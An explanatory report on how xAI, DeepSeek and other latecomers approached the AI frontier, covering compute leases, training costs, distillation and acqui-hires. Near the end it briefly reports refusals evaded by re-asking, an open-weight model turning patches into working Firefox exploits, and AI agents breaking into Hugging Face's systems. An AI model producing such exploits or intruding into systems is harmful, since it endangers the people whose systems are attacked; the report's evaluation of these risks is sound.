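He also recruited eleven co-founders, mostly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method of adjusting a network's parameters that became standard. Much of what the team needed to know was public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. DeepMind's 2022 paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gave a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens.

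xAI built its data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, very quickly. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, puts the time to bring the first cluster of chips online at 122 days for Colossus 1 and 91 days for Colossus 2. It compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison is a little generous, because xAI put Colossus 1 inside an existing factory and the 122 days cover only the first cluster.

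xAI also ran gas turbines on site, so it did not have to wait for the grid to supply all its power. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued over them in April 2026. Inc. Russia reports the plaintiffs' claim that xAI was running 46 turbines with permits for only 15. xAI replied that state law requires no permit for mobile turbines that stay on their trailers, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. SpaceX plans to spend another $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, most of it on mobile ones.

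xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023. In February 2025, Grok 3, which xAI trained on Colossus, took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Grok 4 followed in July, 20 months after the first Grok. SpaceX claims that Grok reached frontier-level results on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions, in less time than other leading developers reported taking. The claim is probably true, but a latecomer should be faster because others have already found out what works.

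The prospectus also gives a rough measure of what catching up cost. Capital spending by the businesses that now form SpaceX's AI unit came to $8.7 billion between the start of 2023 and March 2025, a few months before Grok 4's release. This includes some spending by the social network X and leaves out salaries and rented computers. The same unit spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. A newcomer would now need far more money to follow xAI's 2023 plan.

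### Two mergers and a listing

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025. The purchase gave it a place to offer Grok to hundreds of millions of people, as well as a stream of about 350 million posts a day. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.3 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026). Musk controlled the buyer and the seller both times, so neither price shows what an independent buyer would have paid.

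The second merger gave xAI a parent with a profitable business. SpaceX's connectivity unit, which includes its satellite-internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI unit lost $6.4 billion. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, offering 556 million at $135 each, or $75 billion in all. It listed the expansion of its AI computing among the main uses of the money. Musk expected to keep about 82 per cent of the votes. By then he had dissolved xAI as a separate company.

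### The lease

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later it added part of Colossus 2. Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). By May he was praising Anthropic's senior staff, as reported in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

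The June version of SpaceX's prospectus describes these terms:

- Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two sites.
- It pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and less in May and June 2026 while the capacity comes online.
- After the first three months, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

The three-month minimum was new. In the May version, which Willison (2026) quotes, either side could give notice at any time.

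Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which works out to about $5.30 per chip per hour. That is well above the $2 an hour that an H100 cost to rent around 2024. Part of the difference is that some of the chips are much faster than an H100, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic may also be paying a large premium. Anthropic badly needed chips, and SpaceX had some already running.

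The companies enlarged the deal several times. By the autumn it was worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic is committed to much less, because the minimum periods now end in January and March 2027. With 90 days' notice, the contracts could end in late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Even if Anthropic paid the full price from December until the end of June, it would pay about $22 billion.

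In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. It claimed that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

### What Grok earns and where it stands

Until the lease, the AI unit's revenue was small for the amount of computing power it had. The figures below come from the prospectus, The Decoder, Fortune (2026) and The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

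| SpaceX's AI unit, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.6 | −6.4 | −2.5 | −1.3 | +0.4 |

More than half of the 2025 revenue came from advertising on X. An unofficial table of the prospectus figures by jmaietta lists $1.84 billion for advertising and $1.36 billion for "AI Solutions & Infrastructure". The $1.36 billion cannot all have come from Grok, because the same category brought in $638 million in 2023, when Grok was available only in the last weeks of the year.

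OpenAI earned about $7,500 in 2025 for each H100-equivalent it had at the end of that year, compared with $3,900 for Anthropic and $2,200 for xAI, excluding xAI's advertising revenue. The chip counts are estimates, and many of the chips arrived too late in the year to earn much. But xAI had about half as much computing power as Anthropic and less than a third of the revenue, which helps explain why it leased computers to a rival.

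The AI unit's profit in the third quarter of 2026 depended heavily on one customer. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed "Customer B" brought in 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, and that Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic. That is about $5.0 billion, or two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue. It nearly equals the $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic bought at short notice that quarter, so SpaceX may have supplied most of that compute. The unit's other $2.5 billion includes rent from Google and the start-up Reflection AI, advertising on X, and sales of Grok and of Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August. Without Customer B, the unit would almost certainly have made a large loss, since SpaceX has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone rents them.

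Grok has fallen behind schedule and behind its competitors. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5, the next major version, would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world by every measure. SpaceX was still training it at the start of June. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* noted that month that Grok 4 scored below models from more than ten competitors.

In July SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor's help. Musk called the model "Opus-class", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Its output cost $6 per million tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*.

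At the start of August 2026, xAI was still within ten points of the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its model within that range was presumably Grok 4.5, since Grok 4 was more than 15 points behind the record.

### Whether money and chips are enough

xAI is the best evidence that money and chips can get a developer close to the frontier, since it had no earlier models, few customers and no parent company when it started. But they don't seem to be enough on their own. Meta had plenty of cash and more computing power than xAI at the end of 2025, yet no Meta model has led Epoch's index since GPT-4 came out or, as far as the index shows, come as close as Grok 4 did in July 2025. xAI also seems to have used its money and chips less efficiently than OpenAI did, since Grok 4 probably needed several times as much training compute as GPT-5, which beat it a month later.

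The other reading is that a developer cannot stay at the frontier without customers. SpaceX could rent out any chip that it uses to train or run Grok. If Anthropic can earn more from a chip than Grok does, it can pay more rent than Grok brings in, which gives SpaceX a reason to lease the chip. A year's rent under the original lease was about eleven times the AI unit's 2025 revenue from products and infrastructure. Musk said at the time that his company did not need all of the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026).

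The second reading explains the lease well, but not why Grok 5 was late. Musk's deadline passed before Anthropic rented any computers, and SpaceX was spending more on AI than ever. The trouble may have been technical or organisational. Six of xAI's twelve founders, counting Musk, had left by February 2026, and a company can replace chips more easily than the people who know how its models work. Inc. Russia cites analysts who thought that Grok had lost popularity and left servers idle, but SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. Many of them probably use Grok free inside X, so they bring in little money to pay for the chips.

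SpaceX says it is still trying to lead. It argues in its prospectus that control of chips, power and data centres will decide the future of AI, and that it has enough computers for both its own models and its tenants. It expects to train models with several trillion parameters. It also plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel, and to put data centres in orbit from as early as 2028, though it warns that these projects may never be commercially viable. SpaceX points out that the short exit clause lets it take capacity back for its own work if needed.

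Critics see the business differently. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) calls SpaceX a "neocloud", a new kind of cloud company that rents out AI chips, and KSL says the business is closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* accepts that the Anthropic deal gives the AI business some commercial substance, but says the AI unit used $14 billion of cash in 2025, while Starlink generated nearly all of SpaceX's cash.

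The critics are right about where the money comes from, but rent from rivals can also pay for training, so SpaceX has not necessarily given up on Grok. Its computing capacity had reached 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. How SpaceX uses Colossus when the minimum periods end in 2027 will be better evidence of its priorities than its prospectus is.

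### Safety at a late entrant

xAI tended to release models first and document their safety later. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish at launch. Safety researchers at both of those companies criticised it publicly. xAI published a model card that August, along with the final version of its *Risk Management Framework*.

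The framework sets numerical limits, which makes it easier to check than a general promise. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, before release. xAI assesses the risk of losing control of a model with a test called MASK, which measures how often the model lies under pressure, and sets the limit at half the time. That limit is very weak, and lying on such a test is at best a loose guide to whether people could lose control of the model.

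xAI also had public failures. The day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI blamed a faulty update to the chatbot's instructions. Around the end of the year, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI tightened the restrictions after an international outcry, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

Pressure to catch up could explain this, and the rush to build Colossus fits that explanation, but the comparison with other companies fits it less well. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D in its *AI Safety Index*. Meta, which had been doing AI research for more than a decade, also got a D. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, although Anthropic started more than five years after OpenAI.

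## DeepSeek and training near the frontier at lower cost

xAI got close to the frontier by outspending its rivals on a training run. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou attached to a Chinese hedge fund, got close with far less money. In December 2024 it published V3, a language model that scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests, and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later, investors who feared that developers would need fewer chips wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day.

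### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek published this breakdown in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

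The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek ran 2,048 of them for just under two months. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not pay this bill.

DeepSeek itself pointed out that the total leaves out earlier research and the experiments it ran to choose its design and data. The total also leaves out wages and the price of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this. If V3's final run made up a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as Epoch estimates for OpenAI's final runs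 in 2024, all of that compute would have cost about $56 million at the same rental price.

So DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a reasonable figure for the cost of one training run. It can be compared with the $700 million calculated for Grok 4, but not with OpenAI's or Anthropic's annual spending.

### How DeepSeek reduced the cost

Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. A language model has many layers, and each layer normally contains a large block of parameters that processes every token. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced this block with many smaller ones, called experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes two kinds. Shared experts process every token, while a small component called a router chooses 8 of 256 other experts for each token. It works like this:

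1. The router compares the token's current numerical representation with a list of numbers for each of the 256 experts, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert process the token.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A model that used all 671 billion for every token would need 18 times as many operations, and its pre-training would have cost about $97 million at the same efficiency. That model would probably have been better, so the saving for a given level of quality is less than a factor of 18.

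If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them have too much work while others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small score adjustment that affects only whether the router picks it. Suppose expert A scores 0.62, expert B scores 0.60, and the router can pick only one of them. If A has been overloaded, its adjustment might fall to −0.03, and the router picks B.

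DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. If a group of numbers contains one very large value, the computer has to scale the whole group down to fit it, and the smallest numbers round to zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups separately, often only 128 numbers at a time, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. It kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. It also moved running totals to more precise storage after every 128 additions, because the H800's own totals were off by up to 2 per cent in a preliminary test. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit version's.

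The H800's slow connections were also a problem because V3's experts sit on different machines. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote software that let chips send data for one batch of text while calculating on another, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

The rule of thumb for pre-training compute gives

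6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing V3's training compute by 2,664,000 chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, or 35 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, compared with the 40 per cent assumed in the Grok 4 example. DeepSeek's engineering therefore seems to have brought a chip with reduced capabilities up to roughly normal speed, and the cost was low mainly because the run was small. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times V3's, and its speculative figure for Grok 4 is about 150 times V3's.

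Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 fit the existing trend in training costs. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. With costs falling about fourfold a year, he said, someone was bound to train such a model for a few times less. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, but he did compare the cost of one training run with that of another.

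### DeepSeek V4 and the other Chinese developers

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. According to The Decoder, it was then the largest open-weight model available, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 1.1 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with 754 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times V3's total.

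V4's main technical advance is in handling long texts. A model normally compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. V4 compresses the record of earlier tokens and, in some layers, looks up only the most relevant parts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and a tenth of the memory for earlier tokens that its predecessor V3.2 needed. This matters for AI agents, which have to keep track of what they have done during long tasks. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

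DeepSeek is no longer clearly the leading Chinese developer. Alibaba's Qwen models are by far the most popular open-weight family, with nearly a billion downloads, according to the South China Morning Post. Z.ai's GLM models have done best on cyber tests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service, first performed as well.

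| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general capability | Published October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cyber | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures come from Epoch AI and the cyber figure for October from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which published its results in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

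On 70 short tasks in AISI's tests, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer test, models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results do not mean that either model could break into a well-protected company.

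Epoch's four-month figure may understate the lag. Open-weight models averaged eight points behind on its index over the same period, and at their recent pace of 14 points a year, the leaders would take nearly seven months to gain eight points. The two measures can differ because the record rises in jumps. Developers can also train their models towards well-known public tests, which would make the lag look smaller than it is in real work. AISI's results may slightly overstate the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

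The lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but what has happened since is unclear. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the later figure of six to seven months does not prove that the gap has widened. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

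### How much better methods help followers

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed fell by half about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, while Amodei estimates a factor of four.

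*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, challenged the usual interpretation. The earlier work implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over those years. The researchers tested the main innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, but together these explained less than a hundredfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. If they are right, better methods help large developers more than small ones.

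Better methods may also fail to close the gap because the leader can use them too. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in a 2023 paper that greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given capability, but also lets the developer with the most compute reach a higher one. Followers can therefore keep matching the leader's earlier capabilities without necessarily getting any closer to its current ones.

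Epoch's estimates for particular models suggest that general progress explains only part of what the followers have achieved:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

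If the compute needed halves every eight months, a follower three months behind should need about 77 per cent as much as the leader, or 71 per cent at Amodei's faster rate. The updated R1 used about 12 per cent as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the difference could come from errors in the estimates or from training the model to do well on the tests. DeepSeek may also have been unusually good at training with less compute. The leading American developers offer another explanation, that Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models.

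### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. If the developer owns the teacher, it can also use the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the answer alone. DeepSeek does this with its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to match them.

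Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, works very well. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained on R1's answers solved 73 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent. Distillation needs much less compute because training the teacher has already produced good answers to learn from. But the student learns only what the teacher can already do, so a developer that relies on distillation will find it hard to take the lead.

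OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accusations have continued, and in November Mowshowitz described GPT-6 Astra on his blog, thezvi, as the new favourite target.

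DeepSeek replied to the OpenAI accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's pre-training data, taken from the web, included pages with answers from those models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. Critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

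Nobody outside the companies can check the training data, but the number of exchanges gives some indication of how much distillation could have helped. If each of the 150,000 exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek got 300 million tokens from Claude, about a hundred-thousandth of the text it used to pre-train V4. Fairly small amounts can still matter late in training, since DeepSeek's R1 experiment used only about 800,000 examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have mattered a great deal. Distillation probably makes followers' models better than their compute alone would suggest. It does not explain why V3 was cheap to pre-train, because that follows from its active parameters and its number of training tokens, whatever the source of the text.

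### Why the lag could grow

The measured lag runs from one release to another, so it leaves out any time a leader keeps a model private. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower releases an equal one in August. The measured lag is four months, but by then the leader has had the capability for seven. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If leaders keep more of their best models private, followers will also have less to distil.

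A private model can also speed up its owner's research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents for programming, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic warned investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Neither is proof, because heavier use of agents does not mean equally faster research, and companies have legal reasons to mention every risk in a prospectus.

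If the acceleration is real, a lag measured in months will understate it. If leaders and followers both improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and the followers are eight points behind, the lag is about seven months. If the leaders then double their speed and the followers do not, the gap after a year is 22 points, nearly three times as wide, but the lag is only about nine months. Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they rent from the leaders, so the leaders gain a lasting advantage only if their private tools stay well ahead of what they sell.

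American export controls are meant to widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. The United States began to cut China off from the best AI chips in 2022, as Fortune (2026) recounts, but Chinese developers have since come very close to the frontier. The controls have been slow to take effect, partly because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and smugglers have supplied other chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI also read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and found that they still rely on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives. The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from training good models, but they may do more to limit how many experiments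 those developers can run and how many users they can serve.

Money may be the more serious constraint. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of an Epoch report from October, puts annualised AI revenue at about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The total is $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures are rough, and the research firm Rhodium Group puts DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Rhodium also estimates that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

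Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to earn money from the model. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 26 August 2026 and published the weights the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it there, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's use on the marketplace fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

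Investors have made up some of the shortfall. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. Rhodium's Logan Wright thinks they will depend heavily on a favourable stock market, which has historically been unreliable in China. Chinese developers could also become less open. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which it published in July, requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate commercial agreement, and Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. If the best Chinese developers stop publishing their strongest models, the open-weight lag will grow even if they keep pace with American developers.

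### When a capability spreads

For now, a capability that only two or three companies have is likely to be available for download within a year. Those companies can monitor their users, block dangerous requests and withdraw a model, but none of this works on a copy that somebody else is running. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI found that recent open-weight models rarely refused its cyber tasks anyway. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got round this by asking again.

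DeepSeek's models are also cheap to use. One long attack attempt in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Even at four bits per parameter, V4-Pro needs about 800 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a home computer, but anyone can rent a large enough server.

In October 2026, Epoch researchers used one such model, GLM-5.3, to attack six releases of the Firefox browser. They targeted flaws for which Mozilla had published fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model never refused, and it turned the fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed.

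Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such tools can prevent millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as criminals can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both views and adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models' cyber risks reportedly does not cover open-weight ones.

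Papadatos has the better argument about timing, since an attacker needs only one unpatched system. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before everyone has similar tools. The lag was four to seven months in the 2026 cyber measurements. A safety rule that binds only the leading developers can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by about that long, and the delay helps only if someone repairs vulnerable systems in the meantime.

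## Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI, absorbed by larger companies

Unlike DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund to pay for its chips, three American start-ups that also wanted to train their own models, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI, depended on venture capital. Between March and August 2024, their leaders left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively. Each of those companies licensed the start-up's technology and hired its key people without buying the start-up itself. Lawyers and regulators usually call this kind of licence-and-hire deal an "acqui-hire".

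### What the three companies built and what became of them

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. *Microsoft's Pseudo-Acquisition of Inflection AI* (Solis, 2024) puts its total funding at $1.5 billion and its valuation at $4 billion. Inflection trained its own models and worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on a large cluster of chips. Its product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a sympathetic companion.

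On 19 March 2024, Microsoft, which had invested in Inflection, announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and others from the start-up. The hires made up almost the whole team. Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million for a licence and about $30 million for Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post. Some investors got back 1.5 times what they had put in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024). At that rate, the combined $650 million would have repaid only about $430 million of the $1.5 billion invested, so the payments can't have given every investor that return.

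Inflection then appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. It asked CoreWeave for a partial refund. In August 2024 it limited how much free users could talk to Pi, to reduce the load on its chips.

Adept trained models to operate ordinary software on a user's behalf. David Luan, a former vice-president of OpenAI, founded it with other researchers from OpenAI and Google. In March 2023 it raised $350 million at a valuation of at least $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2024, Luan and four other co-founders joined Amazon's artificial general intelligence team. *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that Amazon hired about two-thirds of Adept's staff and licensed Adept's models and datasets.

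Amazon did not disclose the price. In *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, Albergotti (2024) reports that Adept would receive about $25 million and that its investors would get back roughly the $414 million they had put in. These amounts total about $440 million, though Amazon may have paid less if Adept still had cash of its own. The remaining third of the staff stayed to build AI agents for businesses.

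Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper. The company trained its own language models and used them for chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. It had raised $193 million, most recently at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

In August 2024, Google hired both founders of Character.AI and some of their researchers in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The company's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. Quartz relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that getting Shazeer back was the biggest factor in the deal's price. By January 2026 he was co-leading Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

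About a fifth of Character.AI's employees moved to Google, while the rest stayed and received ownership of the company, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*. Character.AI stopped training its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama. A year later, its executives were discussing a sale or new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau's *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits from families who blamed the chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm.

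None of the three start-ups was among the eight developers within ten points of the record on Epoch's index in August 2026.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described the Inflection deal in unusual detail, though it removed the prices and many other facts from the published text. The main steps were these:

1. Inflection and its shareholders promised not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft made its job offers conditional on this promise.
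2. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence, which let Inflection keep its technology and license it to others. The licence also meant that the new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.
3. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees individually. Those who accepted ended their old contracts and signed new ones.
4. Inflection used the fee to pay investors.
5. Inflection carried on under new managers, with its name and its chatbot. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to the company and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a while.

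A buyer can do all this quickly. American law requires companies to notify the authorities of most large mergers and wait for a review before completing them. Microsoft's and Google's payments were far above the threshold, which is $133.9 million in 2026 and was slightly lower in 2024, and Amazon's very probably was too. But Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains that the requirement applies only when a company acquires "assets or stock". A company that buys no shares and takes only a non-exclusive licence can argue that it has acquired neither. It can then put the new team to work at once, which is valuable because the lead in AI changes so often.

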